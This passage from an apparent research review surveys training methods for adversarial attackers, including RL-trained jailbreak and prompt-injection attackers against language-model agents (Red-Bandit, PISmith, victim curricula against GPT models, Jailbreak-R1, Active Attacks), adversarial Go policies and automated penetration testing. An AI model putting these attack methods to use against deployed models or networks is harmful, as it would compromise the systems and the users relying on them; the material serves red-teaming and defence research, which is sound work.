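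The third game was an abstract ball game with four players, each of whom chooses one of four actions. In most positions, only one of the 256 combinations is best. Teams trained with drills got better final results than any of the baselines but still fell short of the maximum. In the position nearest the opponents' goal, 54% of runs ended with the team favouring the wrong combination. Fosong and colleagues think that players who were still exploring made their teammates' good actions look bad, so teams settled for combinations that no player could improve alone.

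All three games are about cooperation within a team. The drills divided the work among players, so a defender never had to learn a forward's job. An attacker on the hilly grid would have to learn every part of the work itself.

### Attackers that choose from a library

Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, built an attacker to create dangerous but realistic scenes for training self-driving systems. It drives a car in simulated traffic and tries to cause trouble for another car. The attacker learned skills from recordings of simulated drivers. Each skill is a manoeuvre lasting about a second, such as braking hard or cutting in. The researchers separated skills that led to a collision or near miss from harmless ones, and trained a separate network to suggest each kind in a given situation.

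To attack, the system first generates 32 possible paths for its car. A scoring network predicts how close each path would bring the two cars and how much the victim would have to change its driving. Closeness is scored as

$$f = e^{-d/8}$$

where $d$ is the shortest distance between the cars in metres, so passing within two metres scores 0.78 and passing within eight scores 0.37. The attacker follows the best path at first. Shortly before the moment of greatest danger, it switches to its dangerous skills, choosing each one in response to what is happening on the road.

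An earlier method, CAT, picks from the same 32 paths by a simple rule and doesn't react to the victim. Drivers got through 29.6% of CAT's scenes safely and 31.9% of SEAL's, so the skills made the attacker no more dangerous. They did make its driving more realistic, reducing a measure of how far it differed from real traffic from 0.167 to 0.108. Across five sets of test scenes, the success rate of drivers trained on SEAL's scenes was on average 21.5% higher, in relative terms, than with the best rival method. On difficult scenes from real traffic, they succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 28%.

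*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to language models. It trained ten attackers, each specialising in one style of harmful request, such as role play or slang. Each specialist is a small set of extra parameters added to the same language model. A specialist received a reward when a safety classifier judged its message unsafe, so it could train without a victim. Once the attack begins, a selection rule learns from the victim's replies which specialists work best.

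One of the two rules they tested gives specialist $i$ the score

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

and picks the highest. Here $\bar{x}_i$ is its success rate so far, $n_i$ is how often the attacker has used it, and $t$ is the total number of messages. After 100 messages, a specialist with a 60% success rate over 50 uses scores 1.03, while one with a 40% success rate over five uses scores 1.76. The rule therefore prefers the second specialist, because five uses reveal little about how good it is.

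This exploration makes early attempts less likely to succeed. Against GPT‑4o, a model from 2024, the attacker succeeded on its first attempt in 29.8% of test cases, compared with 48.2% for an earlier method, Atoxia. Within ten attempts, the attacker succeeded in 93.3% of cases, compared with 82.4% for Atoxia. Any reply without certain refusal phrases counted as a success, which is a lenient standard. When a trained classifier judged the replies, the attacker still succeeded in 85.0% of cases within 20 attempts against Llama 2 7B, an older open model.

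Ziakas and colleagues also measured training and selection separately, using single attempts against Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Styles chosen at random | Styles chosen by a selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained specialists | 55.8% | 58.7% |

Training helped more than selection. Once the specialists were trained, selection added only 2.9 percentage points, or three of the 104 test cases. The table doesn't include a single attacker trained on all ten styles for the same total time, so it doesn't show whether ten specialists are better than one such attacker.

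Red-Bandit chooses from a library of specialists instead of learning skills in sequence. The specialists have separate parameters, so training one can't damage another, and researchers can add an eleventh without retraining the first ten. But no specialist can build on what another has learned. A library therefore doesn't help with a skill that is too hard to learn from scratch, though an earlier training stage might. Red-Bandit also needs only one of its skills to produce a successful message, whereas a target path on the hilly grid needs all its segments. An attacker with a skill for each segment would still have to learn to combine them.

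### When earlier training hurts

Negative transfer occurs when earlier training makes a new task harder to learn. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, measured it as

$$T_k = R_{k,k} - R_k^{\text{single}}$$

where $R_{k,k}$ is the success rate on task $k$ just after training on it in sequence, and $R_k^{\text{single}}$ is the success rate after training on it from scratch. A negative $T_k$ means that the agent would have been better off without the earlier tasks.

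In one experiment by Ahn and colleagues, a simulated robot arm could learn from scratch to push an object around a wall, with a success rate of about 80%. When its network had first been trained on a sweeping task, it failed completely. It then learned a third task, closing a window, much more successfully, so the network had not simply lost its ability to learn. Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 experiments with pairs of tasks, all of which the arm could learn individually. The damage varied with the tasks, their order and the algorithm. It was generally worse with PPO than with SAC, which learns from stored experience.

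Tasks that seem closely related can also interfere. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks for 500,000 steps each. Perpendicular parking seemed to help them learn diagonal parking. In another experiment, agents did worse at both, possibly because they had picked up bad habits when they first tried to learn parallel parking.

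Forgetting is the opposite problem, in which new training destroys an old skill. It can do harm even when only the final task matters, because the final task often needs the old skill. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, showed this with a robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall. The arm already knew how to do the last two tasks, but it forgot them while learning the first two because it seldom got far enough to practise them. In the end, it did no better than an arm trained from scratch.

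An attacker that learned the segments of a path backwards would be in much the same position. It would know how to control the end of the path, but the victim would rarely get there while the attacker was learning to control the beginning.

Systems that defend against attackers forget too. *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (2024) describes a false-data detector trained against a series of attackers, with a warm start each time. After the detector trained against a second attacker, its accuracy on the first fell from 71.6% to 23.6%. Researchers still can't predict such losses well, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect of task similarity on forgetting as an open problem.

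### Remedies and their costs

Rehearsal means practising old skills while learning new ones. Wołczyk and colleagues stored situations from the earlier training and penalised the new policy for behaving differently in them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big) \Big]$$

Here $B$ is the store of situations, $\theta$ is the new policy's parameters, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's. With this penalty, the arm completed all four parts 80% of the time. The method failed when the researchers applied the penalty to whatever situations the arm was currently in instead of those in $B$, because this also made the arm imitate the old policy in the first two parts, which that policy had never learned.

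This kind of rehearsal takes few resources, but it can preserve behaviors that no longer help the attacker. Repeating whole episodes from earlier stages takes more. If an attacker were trained on 24 million victim trips and a fifth of them repeated old stages, the repetition would use 4.8 million trips. Storing old experience avoids new trips but takes up space. In the parking experiments, the agent trained with SAC retained perpendicular parking until new experience began to displace the old records in its replay buffer.

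Rehearsal also doesn't prevent negative transfer. On a sequence of tasks that Ahn and colleagues chose for their difficulty, plain warm starts with SAC lowered the success rate on new tasks by 50 percentage points on average. Rehearsal almost eliminated forgetting, but the success rate on new tasks still fell by 51 points. Their method reduced the drop to four points. It resets the learning network before every task, then copies each finished skill into a second network that rehearses the old ones.

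But resetting the network removes any head start from earlier stages. Ahn and colleagues lost little by this because their robot could learn every task from scratch. An attacker with a cold-start problem on the final stage would face that problem again after a reset.

Freezing a skill protects it completely. In progressive neural networks, which Narvekar and colleagues describe, each new task gets its own set of parameters, which can draw on the frozen ones from earlier tasks. The network grows with every task and has to be told which task it is facing. A frozen skill also can't adapt, so if an attacker's skill for the first segment builds a hill that blocks the third, the attacker has to work around the hill or learn a replacement skill. A softer method penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old skill. In Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments, this penalty did better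 than a plain warm start but consistently worse than the best form of rehearsal.

Joint fine-tuning, which the football teams used, trains all the skills together on the full task. This lets the skills adapt to one another, but the full task usually takes the most resources to practise. Agents can also forget skills if rewards are slow to arrive. In the cooking game, for example, the agents earned no reward while they were still learning to pass the tomato, and a term in the algorithm that encourages random exploration gradually eroded their other skills.

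To solve this, Fosong and colleagues trained a classifier that estimates whether a player is in a familiar situation. If so, the player explores less and stays closer to what it learned in the drills. In an unfamiliar situation, the penalty for departing from old behaviour is 36 times weaker. The method improved results in the cooking game and the abstract ball game but not in football, where the extra randomness seemed to make players dither instead of running in a straight line.

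### A fair test of transfer

To credit transfer with an improvement, researchers have to compare attackers on the same final task after the same total amount of training. If the curriculum has $K$ stages and stage $k$ takes $N_k$ steps, the attacker without a curriculum should get

$$N_{\text{direct}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} N_k$$

steps on the final task alone. For an attack on a learning victim, it makes more sense to count the victim's trips, since they take up most of the time. Suppose four stages take 2, 4, 6 and 12 million trips. The directly trained attacker should then get 24 million trips on the full target. If it got only 12 million, the staged attacker might win simply because it had trained for twice as long.

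Both attackers also need the same learning algorithm and equally careful tuning. Ideally, researchers would count the work of designing the curriculum as well, but Narvekar and colleagues note that most studies leave it out, partly because the human effort and knowledge involved are hard to measure.

The football study comes close to this standard, apart from the tuning. Wołczyk and colleagues' result for plain fine-tuning is more discouraging than it first appears, because the fine-tuned agent did no better than one trained from scratch despite all its earlier training. Neither SEAL nor Red-Bandit compares an attacker that learned in stages with one that spent the same total time on the final task.

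## Training against a sequence of stronger victims

Researchers can keep the attacker's goal the same and start with a victim that is easier to beat, instead of splitting the target behaviour. Once the attacker succeeds often enough, it keeps what it has learned and moves on to a stronger victim. Researchers have trained attackers this way, first in the board game Go and more recently against language models. The victims in most of these experiments don't learn, so each attempt takes one game or one message instead of a round of victim training.

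### Working up to the best Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. A new attacker loses almost every game to KataGo, so they started with an earlier, weaker version. They could do this because KataGo's developers had published versions from throughout its training. Each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, the researchers replaced the victim with a later version. For their second attacker, they then strengthened the latest version by letting it search further ahead before each move.

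Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against the latest version of KataGo when KataGo played without searching ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this and trained the second attacker, which lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and captured the whole ring. The second attacker won 95.7% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play Go well.

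These results all come from attackers trained with the curriculum, so they don't show how much the curriculum helped. The attackers also didn't face a complete cold start, because their networks learned to predict details such as which player would control each point on the board, and so could learn something even from games they lost.

The second attacker also no longer did well against the earliest version it had trained on, although it did well against the latest version and one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. The attacks it had learned against the earliest version didn't work well on the later ones. Different versions seem to have different weaknesses, so an attacker may later have to replace the tricks it learns against an early victim.

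KataGo's developers later added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the attacker then won none of 50 games against one of the new versions. Wang and colleagues trained the same attacker further, using about half as much compute as its original training, and it won 47% of games against that version playing with 4,096 steps of search.

### Prompt injection when successes are rare

Attackers of language models often learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. A common algorithm for this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. In prompt injection, each training case combines a task that the user wants done with a different task that the attacker wants done. The attacker writes $K$ messages for the case. Message $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the victim carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then computes an advantage for each message:

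$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the attacker more likely to write messages with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others. If one message out of 15 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.7 and that of each failure is about −0.27.

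In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that this works badly against a well-defended victim. The attacker settles on the few messages that happened to succeed and writes near-copies of them instead of discovering new ones. Even if it keeps exploring, its many failures outweigh its few successes in training.

Their method, PISmith, has a remedy for each problem. The first is a bonus for varied wording, which applies only when variety falls below a set level and is up to ten times as strong when successes are rare. The second multiplies the advantage of each successful message by

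$$\gamma(\bar{r}) = 1 + 4 \max\left(0, \frac{0.5 - \bar{r}}{0.5}\right)$$

With one success in 15, the multiplier is about 4.5. It falls to 1 once half of the messages succeed.

The researchers tested PISmith against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection, on 13 sets of tasks. The attacker trained on 100 cases from one of these sets. In single attempts, PISmith succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for plain GRPO. Its success rate fell to 9% without the bonus for variety and to 57% without the extra weight on successes. Better exploration was therefore enough to beat this victim without a curriculum.

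RL-Hammer, a 2025 method from Yuxin Wen and colleagues, trains the attacker against a weak victim and a strong one at the same time, so the attacker has some successes to learn from even if the strong victim blocks every message. In the tests on Meta-SecAlign-8B, RL-Hammer succeeded in 48% of single attempts. On one set of long documents, where the user asks for the answer and nothing else, it succeeded within ten attempts in 4% of cases, compared with 99% for PISmith. Yin and colleagues suspect that what works on an undefended victim is a poor guide to what works on a defended one. RL-Hammer's figures come from the developers of a competing method, though they gave both methods the same attacker model and training data.

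A graded reward might also help, but one is hard to design for prompt injection. Such a reward could, for example, increase as the victim becomes more likely to give a compliant reply. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that this measure matches the real goal only weakly, because a victim can become more compliant and still not use the right tool.

### When every attempt fails

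PISmith needs at least an occasional success to learn from. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues applied it to two newer OpenAI models, GPT‑5.6‑Luna and the more robust GPT‑5.6‑Terra, and it never succeeded against either. If every message in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and remains zero when multiplied by 4.5. The bonus for varied wording can still change what the attacker writes, but there is no success to reinforce.

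The same thing happens if every message succeeds, so an attacker can learn only from groups that contain both outcomes, which the researchers call informative. Let $s(z)$ be the chance that a single message succeeds on training case $z$. The share of groups that are informative is then

$$\Lambda_K = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\,1 - (1 - s(z))^K - s(z)^K\,\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over training cases. The second term is the chance that all $K$ messages fail, and the third is the chance that they all succeed.

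With groups of 16 and the same $s$ for every case, about 1.6% of groups are informative when $s = 0.001$, or roughly three groups in a pass through 180 training cases. When $s = 0.05$, the share is about 56%, or 101 groups, so an attacker that fails 19 times out of 20 still has plenty to learn from. When $s = 0.99$, the share falls to about 15%, so a victim that has become too easy isn't much use either.

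In practice, $s$ varies from case to case, which can greatly change the share of groups that are informative. Suppose the attacker succeeds half the time on a tenth of the cases and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 5%, but only about 10% of groups are informative instead of 56%.

Yin and colleagues' rule for choosing victims is that a stage should begin with enough informative groups:

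$$\Lambda_K(\text{attacker after stage } \ell - 1,\; \text{victim } \ell) \geq \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$ above zero. They don't calculate this share directly. Before each stage, they stop training, run the current attacker against the next victim on the training cases, and check whether it ever succeeds. If it can already beat the final victim occasionally, training moves straight there. Otherwise, they choose the most robust victim that the attacker can sometimes beat. If there isn't one, the curriculum can't continue.

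This test takes far less compute than a failed stage, but it is easy to pass. A single success in 1,800 attempts is enough, although at that success rate fewer than 1% of groups of 16 would be informative. Even with no successes, the true rate could be as high as about one in 600.

### Choosing the intermediate victims

The attacker was Qwen3‑4B‑Instruct, a small open model with four billion parameters. It had only black-box access to its victims. The researchers tested it on AgentDyn, a set of 560 prompt-injection cases in which an agent manages code on GitHub, shops or helps with daily life, but they trained it only on the GitHub cases.

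The table compares several sequences of victims by overall attack success rate on AgentDyn. From weakest to strongest, the four models are GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra.

| Victims in training, in order | Tested on | One attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT‑4o‑mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT‑5‑nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT‑5‑nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
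| Terra | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT‑5‑nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT‑5‑nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Starting with an easy victim wasn't enough. The attacker learned to beat GPT‑4o‑mini, but Luna then blocked almost everything it wrote, so the second stage was close to another cold start. RL-Hammer, which trained its attacker against an undefended model and the final victim together, scored 0% against both Luna and Terra.

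The attacker's messages help explain this. After training on GPT‑4o‑mini, the attacker gave blunt orders that openly contradicted the user, which stronger models learn to reject. After training on GPT‑5‑nano, it wrote messages that seemed compatible with the user's request, and it refined this approach in later stages. A useful intermediate victim therefore has to be weak enough for the attacker to beat but strong enough to resist methods that would fail against later victims.

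The attacker trained only on GPT‑5‑nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra, ten for each of the 180 GitHub cases. After a stage of training against Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts against Terra, or about 34, spread over just 11 cases. If every case had been equally easy, we would expect at least one success in about 31 of them. These few successes were still enough for training against Terra to work. After that stage, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 58.3% of the GitHub cases.

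It did worse on the kinds of task it hadn't trained on, scoring 45.0% on daily life and 31.7% on shopping. Its overall 45.0% against Terra therefore mixes cases from training with new ones. Training against Terra improved its results against Luna from 87.5% to 93.8%, so unlike the Go attacker, it didn't lose its ability to beat an earlier victim.

### Whether more training explains the gain

The curriculum comparison doesn't strictly control for the amount of training. Yin and colleagues used the same attacker model, learning algorithm and training cases in every stage, but they don't report how many steps or messages each stage took. If all stages were equally long, the attacker trained against three victims had three times as much training as the one trained against Terra alone.

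However, extra training can't easily explain the results against Luna. Both two-victim sequences ended with Luna but started with different victims, and one attacker scored 1.4% while the other scored 87.5%. Unless the stages differed enormously in length, the choice of first victim must account for most of this gap.

Longer direct training might not help much. Suppose an untrained attacker succeeds against Terra once in 100,000 attempts. With groups of 16 attempts, about one group in 6,250 would be informative, or one every 35 passes through the GitHub cases. The attacker might need many more informative groups to learn anything reliable.

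The experiments don't show that the order of the victims matters. Researchers could test this by training another attacker on a mix of GPT‑5‑nano, Luna and Terra, with the same total number of messages. RL-Hammer did mix its victims, but one was a weak model with no defences and none was of intermediate strength, so its failure could be due to the gap between the victims rather than the mixing. A mixed attacker might do just as well, because it would succeed against GPT‑5‑nano at the start and against Luna and Terra later, though it would probably waste many messages on Terra before then.

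The results table also gives one figure for each sequence, with no range across random seeds. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 1.6% and 45.0%, but small differences, such as the improvement against Luna after the Terra stage, may not be reliable.

### Attacking victims it never trained on

Yin and colleagues then used the finished attacker on six other models without further training. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 95.4% of cases against DeepSeek‑v4‑flash, 47.3% against GPT‑6‑Luna and 21.8% against Gemini‑3.6‑flash, the lowest of the six. It also scored 87.1% against a version of Qwen3.6‑27B trained to resist attackers that adapt to their victim. Before training, the attacker had scored 0% against five of the six models and 0.2% against the other.

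The attacker succeeded less often when both the victim and the kind of task were new. Against GPT‑6‑Luna, it succeeded in 80.0% of the GitHub cases but only 15.0% of the shopping cases. On AgentDojo, a separate set of 629 cases, it scored 29.9% against Terra, compared with 45.0% on AgentDyn.

Partial transfer can also save researchers from building a new curriculum for every victim. The attacker already succeeded in 35.5% of cases against Meta's Muse‑Spark‑1.2, so the researchers trained it directly against that model, which raised its success rate to 82.3%. The same training raised its success rate against the newer Muse‑Spark‑1.3 from 22.0% to 73.9%.

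The researchers couldn't afford to train the attacker against GPT‑5.6‑Sol, the most robust model in its family. Without that training, the attacker succeeded against Sol in 7.9% of single attempts on the GitHub cases, about four times its rate at the start of the Terra stage. A stage against Sol would therefore pass their test, although nobody knows how successful the attacker would become.

### Weakening or hardening one victim

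A curriculum of this kind needs suitable intermediate victims, which may not exist. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, made their own by weakening copies of a victim. Their attacker learned to write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. They trained each copy on 100 harmful questions paired with harmful answers, going through the examples three times for the weakest copy, twice for the next and once for the strongest. The attacker then trained against the three copies from weakest to strongest, with a third of the training requests for each.

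To test this idea, they trained another attacker directly against the original victim. Its rewards were sparse and didn't rise steadily, while the rewards of the attacker trained with the curriculum rose steadily. This is weak evidence, because the two attackers earned their rewards against different victims. A weakened victim is easier to attack, so rewards would be higher even if the attacker were no better. A fairer test would have compared both attackers' final success rates against the original victim.

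Across eight language models, the whole system succeeded in about 65% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. But the attacker had also learned from 2,000 example attacks before the curriculum began, and without those examples its success rate was about 56%. Imitation is another way to avoid a cold start, so we can't credit the curriculum with the whole improvement.

A developer can retrain a victim to weaken it, but an outsider attacking a closed model usually doesn't have permission to do so. The weakened copy may also be vulnerable to crude attacks that fail on the original, as GPT‑4o‑mini was. The test that Yin and colleagues run before each stage could reveal this early.

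In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) made the victim harder to attack during training. They wanted an attacker that could find many kinds of harmful prompt, because earlier attackers tended to repeat one or two. Every 1,000 steps, they trained the victim to refuse the attacks found so far. Those attacks then stopped earning rewards, so the attacker had to look for others.

Each time the victim changed, the researchers reset the attacker's parameters and deleted its stored experience. They then collected the successful prompts from all the rounds and trained a final attacker to imitate them. The method therefore combines the results of separate searches, each against a victim on which the easiest attacks no longer work.

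The researchers compared Active Attacks with GFlowNet, a method that trains an attacker to produce a range of successful prompts instead of repeating the best one. Both used the same number of reward evaluations, and hardening the victim added about 6% to the training time. The researchers trained one copy of the victim to resist GFlowNet's attacks and another to resist those from Active Attacks, then tested each copy against the other attacker. In experiments with one small model, 31.28% of prompts from Active Attacks got past the copy trained against GFlowNet, while 0.07% of GFlowNet's prompts got past the copy trained against Active Attacks.

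The paper describes this as a gain of more than 400-fold, but a ratio means little when one of the numbers is so close to zero. The result also had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across the three runs. The averages over four victim models, about 28% and 0.2%, are more convincing. The prompts became more varied over the first five rounds, and then their variety levelled off.

This is good evidence that hardening a victim helps an attacker find more kinds of attack. It provides little evidence about cold starts, because the original victim was already easy to attack.

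### When the judge is wrong

All these attackers learn from some measure of success, and the measure can be wrong. In Go, the rules determine who has won. AgentDojo, on which AgentDyn is based, checks whether the agent has carried out the attacker's task, for example by sending money to the right account. Jailbreaks are harder to score because a person or a model has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Researchers usually use another language model for this.

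*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) examines such errors in a system for testing the safeguards on a bank's language models. One type of error occurs in the attack itself, in tasks where the attacker has to hide a specific piece of personal data, such as a phone number, from a program that looks for it. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, the program has nothing to find, and the attack looks like a success.

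The other type of error concerns the victim's reply. If the victim breaks a different rule from the one the attacker was supposed to make it break, a judge may still give the attacker credit. The researchers picked out 274 attacks in which the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had recorded a success but its explanation suggested that it had the wrong goal in mind. One researcher then checked each attack by hand and found that none had achieved its goal. Another automatic judge, Jev, correctly rejected 223 of them, or 81%.

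This shows that agreement between judges is a poor test of accuracy. The researchers trained a small model to copy Opus's decisions, and it agreed with Opus 92% of the time on new cases, but a perfect copy would also have repeated all 274 mistakes. The mistakes don't mean that Opus was usually wrong, because the researchers had deliberately selected suspicious cases.

Liu and colleagues didn't test how these errors affect an attacker's training, but the formula for informative groups suggests that they do the most damage at the start of a hard stage. If an attacker never really succeeds but the judge wrongly records a success in 1% of attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 would appear informative, and the attacker would learn only from the judge's errors. PISmith would make this worse by giving those rare false successes up to five times the usual weight. The same error rate hardly matters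 once the attacker really succeeds half the time.

False successes could also disrupt the curriculum. With a 1% error rate, 1,800 attempts before a stage would produce about 18 false successes, and researchers would start a stage that the attacker couldn't learn from. In Liu and colleagues' system, the attacker starts with detailed goals and gains access to vaguer ones as it succeeds, so a lenient judge could promote it too soon.

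Active Attacks is also open to this problem, since it rewards the attacker whenever a classifier labels the victim's answer as harmful. One of the paper's example attacks is an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the classifier put in the category of specialised advice. Mistakes like this can make an attacker look more successful and its attacks more varied.

Liu and colleagues' system has some simple protections. If the victim's reply is empty or the judge's score is unreadable, the attacker earns nothing and doesn't train on that attempt. If the required personal data is missing, the attack earns no credit for getting past the program. Researchers could also check the successes by hand before each new stage, when there are still few of them (about 34 before the Terra stage).

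## Reducing the attacker's states and actions

A curriculum gives the attacker easier tasks first, but its final stage is as large as the original task. Researchers can also shrink the task by grouping similar situations together or giving the attacker fewer choices. In most of the experiments below, the victims were computer networks or single machines that didn't learn. Two of the experiments included a curriculum, but the stages introduced stronger defences or harder vulnerabilities rather than splitting a target behaviour into parts.

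### Grouping states and changes on a large grid

The last part of Bector's thesis adapts environment poisoning to large environments in two ways. A trained model maps the victim's many states, discrete or continuous, to a small discrete set, and macro actions reduce the number of choices the attacker has to make. The abstract reports the resulting gain in efficiency only for large discrete environments and does not quantify it.

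In a hypothetical example, a 50 by 50 grid is divided into 25 square regions of 100 cells each, and the attacker can raise or lower only whole regions. It then sets 25 numbers per step instead of 2,500. If it also records one typical move per region, its record of the victim's behaviour shrinks by the same factor of 100.

The attacker loses a lot of control in return. Raising a whole region leaves the differences in altitude inside it unchanged, so it affects the victim's steps only at the region's borders. Only 400 of the grid's 4,900 pairs of neighbouring cells lie across a border between regions, so the attacker can influence about 8% of the possible steps. Training cannot produce a target behaviour that includes a turn in the middle of a region.

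Grouping states can also mislead the attacker. Let $\phi(s)$ be the group that contains state $s$. Grouping is harmless if any two states in the same group earn the same rewards and lead to each other group with the same probability:

$$\Pr(z' \mid s_1, a) = \Pr(z' \mid s_2, a) \quad \text{whenever } \phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$$

where $z'$ is the next group and $a$ is any action. The regions on the grid fail this test, since a victim at the edge of a region can leave it in one step and a victim in the middle can't. The attacker's own changes may also spoil a good grouping, because two cells that were alike on the original ground may differ once there is a hill next to one of them.

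Macro actions and state abstraction can still be worthwhile. Plaat cites an overview of planning research in which they reduced computation exponentially. For example, there are about a billion ways to make 15 moves with four options for each move. A planner with ten macro actions that each stand for five moves has only 1,000 sequences to consider, although the right one may not be among them.

### Choosing an action digit by digit

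Penetration testers have many possible actions because they can try each tool on each machine. *Deep hierarchical reinforcement agents for automated penetration testing* (Tran, Akella and colleagues, 2021) trained attackers on simulated networks of 6 to 100 machines. The attacker earned a large reward for finding hidden data and a small one for each machine it broke into on the way. The number of actions grew faster than the number of machines, from 49 on the smallest network to 4,646 on the largest.

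The researchers numbered the actions and had several small learners choose one digit each. With 1,000 actions, for example, three learners each pick a digit from 0 to 9, and the attacker carries out action number

$$a = 100\,a_1 + 10\,a_2 + a_3$$

All the learners see the same state and receive the same reward. The number of learners grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so two were enough for 550 actions and four for 4,646.

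Three learners that each choose one digit have 30 options to evaluate in total, while a single learner choosing all three digits has 1,000. But an untrained attacker that picks digits at random still has only a one in 1,000 chance of choosing any particular action, because all three digits have to be right. The method therefore does little to help an untrained attacker get its first successes, though it may help the attacker learn more from the successes it has.

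Tran and colleagues compared this attacker with a single learner that used a variant of DQN. On networks of 60 and 70 machines, the single learner found the best strategy in only one run out of four. On the network of 100 machines, it made no progress, while the group of four learners began to improve after about 4,000 episodes and later found the shortest attack.

The small rewards along the way probably mattered. Tran and colleagues warn that the method may not find the best strategy when rewards are sparse or the set of actions is extremely large, because each learner's choice affects the rewards of the others. For example, a learner that picks the right first digit gets no credit if another learner picks the wrong second digit. The researchers suggest adding subgoals for tasks with much sparser rewards, which would bring the method closer to staged sub-behaviours.

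Yang and Liu (2022), in *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing*, tested this method after making the simulator more realistic. An action became available only when its preconditions were met, so the attacker gained new options as it discovered more of the network. In this setting, Tran and colleagues' attacker quickly settled on a mediocre strategy and stopped improving.

Yang and Liu's own attacker did better. It counts how often it has used each action and learns to pay less attention to old ones, as a human tester concentrates on a newly discovered part of a network. It also used a different learning algorithm and received a bonus for exploring, so the comparison doesn't show how much the counting contributed.

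Another approach removes the list of actions. *DRL Agent Spaces*, part of the documentation for the network-attack simulator C-CyberBattleSim, describes an attacker that specifies the action it wants as a series of numbers. The simulator then carries out the available action closest to this description. A list of actions would need an entry for every combination of two machines, a vulnerability and an outcome. With 100 machines, 20 vulnerabilities and ten outcomes, that is two million entries, and doubling the number of machines would make it eight million. The description stays the same length however large the network is, but there is a risk that two machines with similar descriptions differ in a way that matters to the attack.

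### Starting with fewer actions

Researchers can also restrict the attacker's actions only at the start of training. Gregory Farquhar and colleagues introduced this idea in 2019 under the name growing action spaces. The agent begins with a few actions, and a schedule adds more:

$$A_1 \subset A_2 \subset \cdots \subset A_K = A$$

A curriculum over actions restricts which actions the agent can take in the earlier stages, while the target behaviour can stay the same throughout. The last stage includes every action, so the restrictions are temporary.

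If the early actions are coarse versions of the later ones, the agent can reuse what it has learned about them. Let $g(a)$ be the coarse action that a detailed action $a$ belongs to. The agent can estimate the value of $a$ as

$$Q_{k+1}(s, a) = Q_k(s, g(a)) + \delta(s, a)$$

where the correction $\delta$ starts at zero. On the divided grid, an attacker that had learned to raise a certain region would begin the next stage by expecting the same benefit from raising any cell in it. It would then learn which of the 100 cells matter.

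The attacker's initial set of actions has to be sufficient for some attacks to succeed. If an attack requires two particular actions in a row, the attacker will find them sooner among 100 actions than among 1,000, but only if the researchers have included both in the initial 100.

Yang and Liu point out that their attacker also gains options, but it gains them by penetrating further into the network, not from a schedule. An attacker that progresses quickly therefore faces a large set of actions sooner.

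### Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations show the attacker which actions are worth trying without changing which actions are available. *GAIL-PT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used this method on Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable practice machine against which the attacker had 593 possible actions. The researchers ran attackers they had already trained and saved the situations and actions from successful runs as demonstrations, rather than collecting them from human experts.

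A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to distinguish the new attacker's choices from the demonstrations, while the attacker learns to make them indistinguishable:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D} \; \Big( \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi}\big[\ln D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim B}\big[\ln\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\big] \Big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker's policy, $B$ is the set of demonstrations, and $D(s,a)$ is the probability, as estimated by the discriminator, that the attacker made the choice. The attacker gets useful feedback on every action, even if the attack fails.

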